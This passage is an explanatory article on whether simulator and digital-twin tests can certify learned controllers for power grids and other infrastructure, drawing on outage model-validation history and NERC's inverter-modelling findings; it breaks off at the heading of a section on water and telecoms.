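# Relying on simulation and digital twins to certify AI controllers of critical infrastructure

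## Learned controllers, simulators and certification

Controllers keep power grids, water systems and communication networks within safe limits by repeatedly adjusting them, some many times a second and some a few times a day. A controller takes in measurements from the system and selects an action, such as opening a switch or starting a pump. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these choices by hand. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also proposed learned controllers, whose rules come from machine learning. These controllers cannot be allowed to experiment freely on a live grid or water supply, so developers train and test them on computer models. The developers would like good results there to count as evidence that the real system will also run safely. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the models resemble the real system.

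### What the controllers do

One routine job of a grid controller is to keep the voltage steady. Voltage drops along a line as customers draw more power, and a controller at the substation corrects it by changing a transformer setting or switching in a bank of capacitors. Another job is line switching. When a line nears the current at which it overheats, opening a breaker elsewhere can send the power by a different route. In a water system, a controller starts a pump when the level in a storage tank falls and stops it when the tank is nearly full, preferably pumping when electricity is cheap. In a data network, a controller spreads traffic over several links and moves some of it when one link becomes congested. On the grid and the data network, a bad choice can cause overloads to spread, because power or traffic moved off one line or link shifts to others, which may then overload too.

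The simplest controller is a hand-written rule, such as "If the voltage stays more than 5 per cent low for thirty seconds, raise the transformer by one step". An engineer can read the rule and work out what it will do in any situation. A model-based optimiser solves the equations of the network at each step to find the cheapest settings that keep every voltage and line within limits. A learned controller is typically a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of numbers that are set by training. It usually has no readable rule and does not solve the network equations while it runs.

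*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares optimisers with learned controllers. An optimiser's answer is theoretically guaranteed to respect the system's limits once the calculation converges, and engineers can trace how the optimiser reached it. However, an optimiser is slow on large problems, and errors in the model's parameters make its answers less accurate. A learned controller needs a lot of computation to train but very little to run. Whether it has any safety guarantee depends on the algorithm, and its workings are mostly opaque.

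Learned controllers are attractive for grids because they are fast and adaptable. Wind and solar output change quickly, and the inverters that connect them to the grid are hard to model. Grid researchers train these controllers almost entirely in simulators, built either from physics or from past data, because trial and error on the real system is too dangerous. Su and colleagues acknowledge this in their review, but also count it an advantage that the methods need no ready-made physical model. For grids that advantage is smaller than it appears, because training still depends on a model, and the model's errors can pass into the controller.

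### Reinforcement learning

Most of the proposals use reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers have tried it on many grid tasks; *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage. Time runs in steps. At each step the controller receives an observation (say, the voltage at every substation) and picks an action (a transformer setting). The system moves to a new state, and a reward comes back. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written π, and training adjusts it to make this quantity as large as possible:

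J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over the possible random outcomes.

The designer has to include safety in this sum. For voltage, Su and colleagues give a measure of violation from the literature, the sum of max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0) over all points of the network, where v is the voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. The total is zero while every voltage is within 5 per cent of nominal and grows with the excess. The designer can multiply it by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The trained policy may ignore the limits if the weight is too small, while too large a weight makes training so cautious that it explores little. Even with a weight in between, the policy can hover near the limits and occasionally cross them. Safe reinforcement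 learning methods handle the limits separately from the reward. Some only discourage violations, while others block unsafe actions at every step, provided that the model used to identify those actions is accurate.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) points out that maximising expected reward gives no hard guarantee against a catastrophic action, especially in a rare disturbance. Expected reward is an average, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare large loss. If we ignore the discount factor γ, a policy that gains one unit of reward every day but causes a failure that loses 1,000 units once in ten years gains about 3,650 units and loses 1,000 over that period. It therefore outscores a policy that does neither.

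### Simulators, digital twins and hardware in the loop

A simulator is a computer model that predicts how a system responds to events and control actions. Each run produces a simulation trace (Liu and David, 2025, *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*), which is a record of the simulated system's behaviour over time. A learned controller can train on these traces. Grid researchers share a platform called Grid2Op and compete in a series called Learning to Run a Power Network. Trained agents have done well on these benchmarks under normal operating conditions, but the benchmark grids do not necessarily match any real grid.

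A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system, which its owner keeps up to date with data from that system. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, prefer to reserve the term for software that can also control the physical plant. They call the software a digital model if people update it by hand, and a digital shadow if it takes in data automatically but can't control the plant. They admit that "digital twin" now commonly covers all three. The ability to send commands matters little for testing a controller, because the test depends on the twin's predictions.

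Unlike an ordinary simulator, a digital twin is calibrated to one site and uses live data from it. A generic model of a pumping station might use the manufacturer's performance curve for the pump, while a twin would use the worn pump's current curve and start each run from the current tank levels. Su and colleagues describe a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe where engineers calibrated a model of the building against actual energy data, trained controllers in it and, in 2020, let them run the heating and ventilation. Spending on heating and ventilation fell by 54 per cent. In an example closer to heavy infrastructure, engineers on Austria's RELY project used a twin to pre-train a controller for starting up a hydropower pump-turbine, then ran laboratory tests, according to a summary published by FFG, the country's research funding agency.

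A digital twin that closely matches live data may still be wrong about a learned controller's effects, because plant records only show what happened after the actions operators took, and the appeal of a learned controller is that it may take different ones. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, call a twin "interventionally correct" if, for essentially every starting state and every possible sequence of actions, it generates the same possible futures, with the same probabilities, as the real system would if someone took those actions. They use a standard result in causal inference to show that records of past operation cannot certify a twin in this sense without strong further assumptions.

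One such assumption is that the records include everything that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome. This can easily fail in control rooms. An operator may open a line because a colleague has phoned about an approaching storm. If the call is not in the records, opening the line will look more dangerous than it is.

The records alone settle little, as an invented example shows. Suppose operators opened a certain line in 10 per cent of overloads, and the overload cleared in nine out of ten of those cases. In the other 90 per cent of overloads operators did something else, so nobody knows what opening the line would have done. A controller that opened the line every time might therefore clear as few as 9 per cent of overloads, if opening it would have failed in all of those other cases, or as many as 99 per cent, if it would have worked in all of them. The economist Charles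 Manski worked out limits of this kind in 1990, and Cornish and colleagues extend them to sequences of actions. The limits rule out a twin that predicts 5 per cent, but not twins that predict 20 per cent and 95 per cent, which would lead to very different policies.

Records can therefore show that a twin is wrong even where they cannot certify it, and Cornish and colleagues built a statistical test to do this. They tried it on a simulator of human physiology, using the records of intensive-care patients. For a grid twin, physics would probably rule out much of that range from 9 to 99 per cent, because the behaviour of current in wires is well understood. Physics helps less in predicting how customers' equipment will react or how people will behave in an emergency. Deliberate experiments on the physical system would also narrow the range, and Liu and David, in their survey of twins for AI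 training, list the chance to run them among a twin's strengths, but operators want to avoid such experiments on a live grid.

A hardware-in-the-loop test includes some of the real system without that danger by connecting real control equipment to a simulated plant or grid. The equipment that will go into a substation, for example, sends its actual signals to a fast simulator, which returns the voltages and currents the equipment would measure there. Such a test can expose faults in timing, wiring or embedded software that an all-software test would miss. The grid is still a model, however, with any errors it had before.

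### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a model or program matches its specification, while validation is checking a model's predictions against measurements of the real system. Suppose a water model contains the textbook formula for friction in a pipe. Engineers verify the model by checking that the formula was coded correctly, and validate it by comparing the pressures it predicts with gauge readings. A correctly coded model can still fail validation if the pipes have corroded since they were last inspected.

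An engineer can verify a hand-written rule line by line, but a neural network controller has no comparable specification for its individual choices, only a reward to maximise and perhaps some limits to respect. Developers can test in the simulator whether the network respects those limits, and for some designs they can prove it mathematically. Either result is about the simulated system, and it applies to the real one only to the extent that someone has validated the simulator for the conditions in question. This is why some other industries judge a model's credibility, or justified trust in its predictions, for one stated context of use, which specifies the exact question the model is used to answer and how much weight the answer will carry.

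### What "certify" can mean

Certifying a controller can mean that a regulator examines the evidence and formally approves the controller for use, or that a testing body issues a certificate of conformity with a published standard. In its most modest sense, it can mean that the utility that will run the controller signs it off after its own acceptance test.

No regulator yet appears to offer formal approval specifically for learned controllers of grids, water systems or networks. The European Union's AI Act does treat AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers assess these systems themselves, without an outside assessor. Those duties do not start until December 2027. They were delayed partly because standards and guidelines were still lacking, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for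 Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

Certificates against a standard seem no further along, at least in energy. In 2025 the Austrian Institute of Technology ran a project that aimed to develop a pathway towards "pre-certification" of digital energy systems. The project's description, FFG's *DES-CERT* (2025), describes existing tools for testing software that controls physical infrastructure as inadequate because they do not scale, do not apply generally and are not widely available. The European Commission is co-funding three projects to develop test facilities for energy AI. One of them, AI-EFFECT, links laboratories in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal and is to include "risk and certification workflows", according to CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe’s energy transition*. These projects suggest that no such certificate exists yet, but the evidence is European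 and confined to energy, so it cannot rule out a certificate elsewhere and has little bearing on water or telecoms. General standards for control equipment may also cover a device that contains a learned policy without addressing how the policy was developed.

The remaining route is the utility's own acceptance test, which is probably how existing controllers entered service. In their review, Su and colleagues list controllers on four gas turbines, in a joint project between the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy, and at four large coal-fired plants in China. The coal-plant experiments lasted between 1 and 1.5 hours and raised combustion efficiency by at most about half a per cent. Su and colleagues conclude that deployment has so far been limited to low-risk, small-scale systems. They advise against using these methods for protective relays, which must isolate a fault within milliseconds,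 or for the core dispatch of a power grid.

Grid operators have reason to be stricter than the owner of a single plant. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) explains that power producers gain from a controller that makes them money, whereas operators are responsible for reliability and so judge new equipment by its worst case. An inverter, for example, may have to stay connected through a disturbance, and an operator can test for that whatever software the inverter runs. Testing a controller that makes decisions for a whole network is harder, and utilities mostly use AI for other things. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning in real-time operations as support for human operators, who receive its recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports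 that utilities apply AI to demand forecasting and maintenance, and that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done or why. Such a utility would have to accept a learned controller largely on its test results, which can come only from simulators and laboratories until the controller is used on live equipment.

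## The case for testing in simulation and the premises behind it

Suppose the operator of a regional grid is considering a learned controller for emergencies. When a line trips or a power station fails, the controller can open and close other lines to redirect the power. If that is not enough, it can shed load, which means disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. Its developers trained it in a simulator of the region's grid, then tested it there on 10,000 emergencies not used in training. In every test, no line stayed overloaded and no blackout spread. The operator now has to decide whether to connect the controller to real breakers.

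The example is fictional but close to current research. Existing emergency schemes shed load or trip lines according to hand-written rules. In *Towards Cyber-Physical Special Protection Schemes* (2022), Summers, Goes and colleagues argue that such rules cover only conditions that engineers defined in advance. They propose a scheme that learns the state of the grid and adapts to unforeseen disturbances. The team, from Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University, built a test bed for the scheme by connecting a real-time simulator of a small grid to an emulated communication network. In the first runs, they disconnected a load and cut off one substation's measurements. These runs showed that the test bed worked, but the learned scheme was still in development.

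### Why operators test in simulators

The main reason to test in simulation is that testing on real infrastructure can be dangerous. Nobody would trip a region's largest power station on a winter evening to test a controller. SEL, an American maker of protection equipment, offers simulator tests of load-shedding schemes because they cannot damage equipment or cut off customers, and because they cover events that are too risky or impossible to stage in the field.

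Serious emergencies are also rare. A region with two a year would need 5,000 years to collect 10,000 of them, whereas a simulator can produce them as fast as the computer allows. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* announces a three-year project to build an AI model that can simulate a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. At that rate, 10,000 emergencies would take less than a second. The project is about planning and running the grid, and its stated aims don't include certification.

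A simulator can also repeat an emergency exactly, once with the controller and once without. Conditions on a live system never repeat exactly, so its operator can't be sure whether a good outcome came from the controller or from mild weather. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) makes a similar case for calibrated twins of buildings, which give testers controlled, repeatable conditions that an occupied building can't provide.

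Qatar's electricity utility used such a comparison to test a countrywide load-shedding scheme. This is the closest precedent for the regional grid example, although the scheme follows hand-written rules. Talfat, Esparza and colleagues (2024), in *A Utility Transmission System RAS That Uses Systemwide Measurements*, explain that suddenly losing more than 1,800 megawatts of generation would cause unstable power swings on the two lines linking Qatar to its neighbours, and protection equipment would then disconnect both. Shedding load within 400 milliseconds would prevent this. The engineers connected the scheme's actual controllers to a real-time simulator and simulated the loss of the country's largest power station, which was supplying 2,220 megawatts. With the scheme switched off, both lines tripped after two seconds, the frequency fell to 48.54 hertz and an older backup scheme shed about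 950 megawatts. When switched on, the scheme shed about 432 megawatts in under 100 milliseconds and the lines stayed connected.

Simulation can also compress time. *Microgrid Controller Testing using HIL and Digital Twins*, from the Australian utility Ergon Energy, describes tests of a "black box" controller, one whose internal logic the buyer cannot inspect. Ergon's engineers connected the physical controller to a digital twin of a small grid with a battery, a diesel generator, solar panels and adjustable loads. They compressed each five minutes of demand into five seconds, so that a year would take about six days, and could fix bugs before the controller went to site. Ergon reports no loss of accuracy. That is plausible for slow decisions such as when to charge the battery, but a sixty-fold speed-up could distort anything timed by the controller's own clock, such as the diesel generator's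 minimum running time, unless the engineers shorten it by the same factor.

### The precedent of existing equipment

Utilities already accept critical equipment on the evidence of simulator tests. The clearest case is high-voltage direct current (HVDC) links, which carry bulk power over long distances or between separate grids. In its technical report *Control and protection systems for high-voltage direct current (HVDC) power transmission systems* (2024), the IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, calls it "mainstream practice" to connect a link's actual control and protection devices to a real-time simulator. The tests listed in the report include routine switching, overloads, grid faults, restoration after a blackout and the failure of a backup system. Britain opened a national centre in 2017 to test each new link this way before it went live, according to offshoreWIND.biz's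 *First UK HVDC Test Centre Open for Business* (2017).

The practice extends to smaller equipment. *Using Digital Twins for Validation of Genset Controllers*, by the utility Ergon Energy, describes a test bench for diesel generator controllers and their later software updates. It runs automated pass-or-fail checks on events such as emergency shutdown, overspeed and failed synchronisation, so engineers do not have to cause them on a real engine. Such rigs have practical limits. Energy Networks Association's *Evaluating RDS GTSOC vs RTDS Replicas for Advanced Control System Simulation* (2026) reports that the simulator replicas now used in Britain are expensive, slow to update and restricted in how much of a network they can represent.

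An operator who rejects simulator evidence for learned controllers therefore seems bound to reject it for much of the equipment already in service. This is a good argument, but hand-written control is easier to test because its thresholds are known. Qatar's fast scheme sheds load when the drop in generation exceeds the spare capacity on the two lines, provided that voltages are high enough to rule out a short circuit. Engineers who know this can test just above and just below each threshold and reason about what happens in between. A neural network has no such list of thresholds, so nobody knows in advance where its decisions will change. Ergon itself warns that neural-network controls often fall outside standard test methods, and sensibly treats this as a reason to use simulators more. But it also means that a set of tests long enough for a relay may be far too short for a learned controller.

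### Proposals for testing AI

Several public bodies want to build test facilities for energy AI. The largest effort consists of three projects co-funded by the European Commission. One of them, EnerTEF, has 25 partners in ten countries and runs until October 2027, according to the energy industry platform Enlit. Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility*, call EnerTEF a "pre-certification environment". Developers can test their software there on digital twins, hardware-in-the-loop rigs and real equipment, and successful products can enter a catalogue of validated services.

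To address drift in the twins, each EnerTEF experiment also specifies how far a twin's signals may stray from those of the real asset, and a larger error triggers an automatic fallback. This safeguard is useful, but it checks the twin only against what the plant is doing, so it doesn't resolve the problem that Cornish and colleagues raised about actions nobody has taken. Sarmas and colleagues report three uses, all far milder than emergency switching: hydropower forecasting, coordination of local networks with small energy resources, and energy management in municipal buildings.

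The AI-EFFECT project comes closer to the regional grid example. According to CORDIS, its German laboratory will compare how well AI and conventional engineering methods relieve congested power lines. Fraunhofer, one of the partners, says the project will define a test method for each use, up to "end-to-end certification". Futurium's *Energy AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes how developers in EnergyGuard, the remaining project, will move from a sandbox to an "Acceptance Environment" with a scoring system for trustworthiness. In its *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (June 2026), the European Commission promised further support for grid operators' digital twins and for regulatory sandboxes in which to test energy AI.

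National bodies have smaller plans. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has decided to run a 12-month pilot, which it aims to start in late autumn 2026 (Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox*). Participants will test AI away from live systems, using data and evaluation criteria agreed beforehand (Ofgem's 2026 consultation decision). According to FFG, Austria's DES-CERT project planned to rerun tests automatically whenever code changes, as software developers do, and to study how several digital agents interact when they control the same infrastructure. The project aimed to produce a proof of concept, not a certificate.

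Companies are making similar proposals for data networks and cooling plants. Nikhil Handigol, co-founder of Forward, which sells network twins, wants operators to test every change on a twin before it goes live. In a TechRadar interview, *Why autonomous networking is in dire need of a digital twin* (2026), Handigol describes a model that reads every device's configuration and traces every path that data could take, but concedes that "a proof is only as good as its inputs". The approach suits networks better than grids, because a network device largely follows its configuration, while a grid's response depends partly on customers' equipment that nobody has catalogued.

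Meta has also trained a controller for data center cooling in a simulator. For the same application, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes to keep testing after deployment. A digital twin simulates each action before it reaches the cooling plant, and the system replaces any action that fails the check with a safe one. This catches some bad choices that earlier tests missed, but it relies on the same twin the controller trained in.

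### The six premises

SEL tells its customers that simulator tests supply "the necessary proof and confidence" that a scheme will keep the power system stable. For the regional grid, getting from 10,000 simulated passes to safe operation takes six premises:

1. The simulator matches the real grid. For the emergencies in question, it correctly predicts what will happen when the controller opens a line or sheds load.
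2. Small errors in the simulator have only small effects on the controller's performance.
3. The test emergencies cover the conditions that matter, including combinations of faults, weather and demand that the region has not yet seen.
4. The controller's score does not come from errors in the simulator. Its good results would survive if someone corrected them.
5. Everything outside the simulator stays as its builders assumed. Telecoms carry the controller's commands, for example, and power stations have fuel.
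6. The grid and the controller stay as they were in the tests.

Testers can gather evidence for each of these premises. The Qatar engineers checked that their simulator matched the grid by comparing it with a fuller model and with real events. They concluded that it was faithful, but give no figures for the agreement. Even a good simulator will be slightly wrong, so the argument also needs the premise about small errors. Suppose the regional simulator predicts 980 amperes on a line rated at 1,000, so the controller leaves the line alone. If the true current is 1,010 amperes, a decision that was safe in the simulator leaves the real line overloaded, even though the simulator was off by only 3 per cent.

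A controller can score highly in simulation because the test set contains few hard cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) presents a learned controller that sets generator output to stop failures from spreading. On a standard test grid with 118 connection points, it succeeded in 97.8 per cent of 1,000 simulated episodes. A fixed rule that ran every generator at half power succeeded in 97.0 per cent. Most of the episodes evidently did not need a learned controller, so the score is weak evidence of how well this one handles the hard cases. The regional operator should check how many of the 10,000 emergencies a simple rule would have passed.

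The premise about where the score comes from is harder to satisfy for a trained controller than for a hand-written rule, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator. A simulated breaker might open and close ten times in a minute, while a real one needs time to recharge its mechanism. A controller that learned to rely on rapid switching would pass every simulated test but fail on the grid.

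Testers can bring some outside conditions into the simulation. The Qatar engineers simulated the kind of slow power loss that a gas supply failure would cause, and Summers and colleagues included the communication network because a scheme that depends on the network can fail when the network fails. Each addition removes one assumption, but every simulation leaves some conditions out. Changes to the grid or the software call for new tests. The automated reruns planned in DES-CERT would make those tests less work, but they would help only if someone had also updated the simulator.

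### What follows if the premises hold

If all six premises hold, the 10,000 passes are strong evidence. Let p be the share of emergencies in which the controller fails, and suppose the tests were independent draws from the emergencies the region will face. The chance of passing every test is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.0003. The operator could therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the controller fails in no more than about 3 emergencies in 10,000. At two emergencies a year, that is at most one failure in roughly 1,700 years, on average.

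Let q be the share of real emergencies for which the simulated verdict is wrong or missing, whichever premise fails. The real failure rate can then be as high as p + q. If q is 2 per cent, the operator can rule out only failure rates above about 2.03 per cent, which is nearly 70 times p. A million passes would make p a hundred times smaller, but the limit would still be just above 2 per cent, because every run uses the same simulator and is subject to the same errors.

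The controller may still be safe when a premise fails, since it might cope with conditions its simulator got wrong, but the operator would need other evidence to know that. Strong support for five premises does not make up for the loss of the sixth. For example, a perfect model of every power line in the region is little help if the command to shed load has to travel over a telecoms network that has just lost power.

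## How well infrastructure models have matched real events

Every large disturbance on a grid lets engineers check whether the simulator matches the real system. They set the model to the conditions just before the disturbance, replay the faults in order, and compare the simulated voltages, frequencies and power flows with the recordings. Grid engineers in North America have published such comparisons since the 1990s. For some of the largest disturbances, the models in use at the time did not predict what happened.

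### The western outage of August 1996

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Three engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal utility in the Pacific Northwest, replayed the event in a simulator (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, 1999).

At 15:42, a 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged close to a tree and arced to it. Its power moved to other lines, and voltages along the lower Columbia River fell. About five minutes later, a relay failure disconnected a smaller line, another line sagged into a tree, and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip because their protection malfunctioned. Power then began swinging back and forth between regions roughly once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75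 seconds after the McNary trips began, the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

Engineers describe such swings by their damping ratio, ζ. Swings die away if ζ is positive and grow if it is negative. When ζ is close to zero, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times the size of the one before. In the recordings, ζ started near zero, fell to −0.0266 and reached −0.0762 shortly before the break-up, when each swing was about 61 per cent larger than the one before.

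Western utilities shared a standard database of models, and each utility supplied the data for its own equipment. When Kosterev and colleagues simulated the day's faults with this database, the swings died away and the voltage held steady. The frequency dipped only 60 per cent as far as it had in reality. A controller trained on the database would have encountered no growing swings in this sequence of faults, so it could not have learned from the sequence how to stop them.

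The engineers had to change five parts of the model before it agreed with the recordings. The database represented the Pacific HVDC link, which carries power from the Northwest to southern California, with two terminals and simple controls. The real link had four terminals, and its controls made its power swing along with the rest of the grid. The database also assumed that large steam turbines raised their output as soon as the frequency fell, although some take minutes to respond. Blocking that response in the model brought the simulated frequency very close to the recording.

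The original model left out automatic generation control, which orders power stations to restore the frequency and the agreed flows between areas. Engineers usually omit it from simulations of this kind. On the day of the event, this control raised output mainly at plants on the upper Columbia, which put more load on lines that were already stressed and lowered the voltage further. The engineers added it to the model, along with the voltage controls and limiters of the plants on the lower Columbia and one operator's decision to cut a plant's voltage support by hand.

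Even then the simulated grid was more stable than the real one. The database treated load in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current, but much of the demand that Saturday came from air conditioners and irrigation. The remaining change was to replace this with a mix of motors and other loads, which made the simulated swings grow as the real ones had, though a little more slowly. Just before the break-up, each simulated swing was about 49 per cent larger than the last, compared with 61 per cent in the recordings.

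Most of the changes described equipment that existed, and the corrected model matched voltages, frequency and the behaviour of individual converters together, so this was more than curve-fitting. The load model has weaker support. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, warned that some details of how loads and control systems behaved that year might never be settled. The mix of motors that reproduces the outage is therefore plausible, but it may not be the mix that was running that afternoon.

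### Testing rules after the outage

The outage led the western reliability council, now called WECC, to require baseline tests of power plants, with updates every five years. Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues (2014), in *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data*, explain how the results feed into the shared models. They also point out that the owner has to take the plant off-line for these tests, that two testing firms can reach materially different results, and that a staged test may miss the extreme conditions that matter most.

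In 1999 Bonneville began recording how plants responded to real disturbances, using phasor measurement units, which take rapid readings timed against a common clock. WECC accepted such recordings as a form of validation in 2006. In Bonneville's experience, 60 to 70 per cent of the models developed by plant owners did not accurately predict how the plants behaved in real disturbances. This is one utility's estimate, but Bonneville had been validating models for longer than anyone else.

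### Solar, wind and battery plants

Most of the plants in those early studies had heavy rotating generators, but solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which are electronic converters run by software. Engineers say a plant rides through a fault if it stays connected and keeps supplying power when a short circuit briefly disturbs the voltage. The grid depends on inverter-based plants to do this, but many have failed to.

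The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids. NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. About 10,000 megawatts of that came between 2020 and 2024, but the number of such plants was growing, so the rise does not show that the average plant got worse. The ten events also do not give an error rate for the models, because NERC selected only cases where something had gone wrong.

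In May 2025 NERC sent the industry a Level 3 alert, a list of "essential actions" that its board has to approve. In the alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), NERC acknowledges that the major events "were not predicted through current planning processes" and that its own studies could not replicate them afterwards. The failure to replicate is more serious. Planners can miss an event because nobody thought to simulate that particular fault, but NERC's engineers already knew which fault had occurred and how the plants had responded, and their models still behaved differently.

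A survey the year before had pointed to one reason. In June 2024 NERC asked the owners of inverter-based plants for their settings, and so few replied by the September deadline that it extended the survey to November. Many owners did not have the data readily available, and several relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. NERC compared the field settings that owners reported for 150 plants with the owners' model files and with the grid-wide models that planners use. The table shows how often they matched.

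| Setting | Owner's model file matches field | Grid-wide model matches field |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Drop in frequency needed to trigger a response | 42% | 35% |
| Rise in frequency needed to trigger a response | 40% | 33% |
| Low voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 38% | 27% |
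| High voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 52% | 37% |

These percentages count matches, not the size of the errors, some of which may be harmless. Owners also reported the field values on a form, and nobody measured them for the survey. The pattern is still worrying. For the low-voltage setting, the owners' model files agreed with their written lists of model parameters in 93 per cent of cases but with the field setting in only 38 per cent, so an auditor who compared only the two documents would have found few errors.

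### Why the plant models were wrong

Some of the errors come from generic models. Simulation software includes a library of standard models, which engineers fill in with numbers for a particular plant. A manufacturer can also supply a model of its own equipment's controls. NERC accepts library models for modelling the whole grid but wants equipment-specific ones for detailed reliability studies. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date* reported that only 7 per cent of owners submitted both kinds.

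Generic models used to be a safer choice. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from a regional reliability body in the American Midwest, explains that the rotating mass of a traditional generator responds to a disturbance predictably, following well-established principles. An inverter's response depends far more on its programming, so two plants of the same size can react differently to the same fault.

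Models can also differ from real events because their protection settings are wrong. An inverter disconnects when voltage or frequency goes outside set limits, so a model with the wrong limits can keep a simulated plant running after the real one has disconnected. Suppose ten 100-megawatt solar plants disconnect when voltage falls below 80 per cent of normal, but the simulator sets the limit at 50 per cent. If a fault lowers the voltage to 70 per cent, the real grid loses 1,000 megawatts of generation and the simulated grid loses none.

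Actual protection settings are often tighter than necessary. NERC (2023) identified about 5,200 megawatts of plants set to trip within the range of voltages and frequencies where its standard says they should not. In the later survey, about two-thirds of protection settings did not use the full capability of the inverters. High-voltage limits also matter. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose.

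Inverters can also measure grid conditions incorrectly. According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), faulty frequency measurements during short circuits led some plant controllers in Texas to interfere with turbines and inverters. Many planning models use smoothed, averaged voltages and are likely to miss such errors. Electromagnetic transient models, which simulate the electrical waveform itself, are more likely to catch them, but they need far more computing power and detailed information about the equipment.

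Finally, a software update can change a plant so that its validated model no longer matches it. NERC's Level 3 alert urges owners to make sure that firmware updates do not reset control parameters to their factory values. If a reset changes a protection limit, the change could easily go undetected in a digital twin, because the limit has no effect on the plant's output until a fault reaches it. The twin would keep matching the live data through months of normal operation.

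### Validating a plant and validating a grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American transmission grid, responded to these failures in October 2023 with Order No. 901. The order required NERC to write mandatory standards for inverter-based plants, including their models. FERC approved the modelling standards in February 2026 in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). The approved definition of validation is the usual one, but verification in these standards means checking a model's structure and parameters against the equipment's documents.

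The standard MOD-026-2 covers models of single facilities, such as a solar farm or an HVDC link, while MOD-033-3 covers the grid model that planners assemble from them. Each planning body must, at least once every 24 months, compare its grid model with the real system's behaviour in steady operation and during a local disturbance.

A grid model has to be checked against both individual plants and the whole grid, because it can pass either check and fail the other. In 1996, no test of a single power station would have revealed that the grid model lacked automatic generation control, because those control signals come from outside the station. Conversely, errors in different plants can cancel out. Suppose a fault makes two plants lose 100 megawatts each, but the simulator shows one losing 200 and the other none. The total loss and the simulated frequency are still right. If the next fault reaches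 only the plant that the simulator showed losing 200, the simulator will overstate the loss by 100 megawatts. A learned controller that decides which line to open needs a simulator that gets each plant's loss right as well as the total.

The new rules exempt owners of plants built before MOD-026-2 took effect from supplying an electromagnetic transient model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators objected that this would prevent planners from assessing their systems accurately. NERC replied that owners could build such models only by deliberately stressing their plants, which would put the grid at risk, and that planners could use generic models with parameters from similar plants. FERC sided with NERC. The decision is defensible, but planners will have to use generic parameters for some of the plants they know least about.

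The standards will also take years to have their full effect. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) gives the timetable for members of Texas RE, the state's reliability body. MOD-026-2 took effect in April 2026, but most of its duties do not apply until April 2029, and owners who verified a model under the older standards can generally wait until ten years after that submission before verifying it again. Planners have little to validate a plant model against unless the plant has a disturbance recorder, and owners have until the end of 2028 to fit recorders to half of their larger existing inverter-based plants and until January 2030 to fit the rest.

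NERC's *FERC Order No. 901 Summary of Milestone 3 Standards Development Update* gives 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation of the modelling standards. *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026) gives 4 November 2026 as the deadline for submitting a further package to FERC, on the studies that planners and operators carry out with the models. In *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027*, Williams tells Texas plant owners that models "not matching real system behavior" are an ongoing risk.

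The load on the grid is changing again while the rules for inverters are still coming into force. Large data centers can disconnect from the grid within moments, and planners need models that predict when they will. PJM (2026), the largest American grid operator, told its members that one of the three standards NERC has drafted for these "computational loads" covers modelling data. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November 2026. Customer load was the last part of the 1996 model to be corrected, and it may again be among the hardest to model.

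### Water, telecoms and joined models

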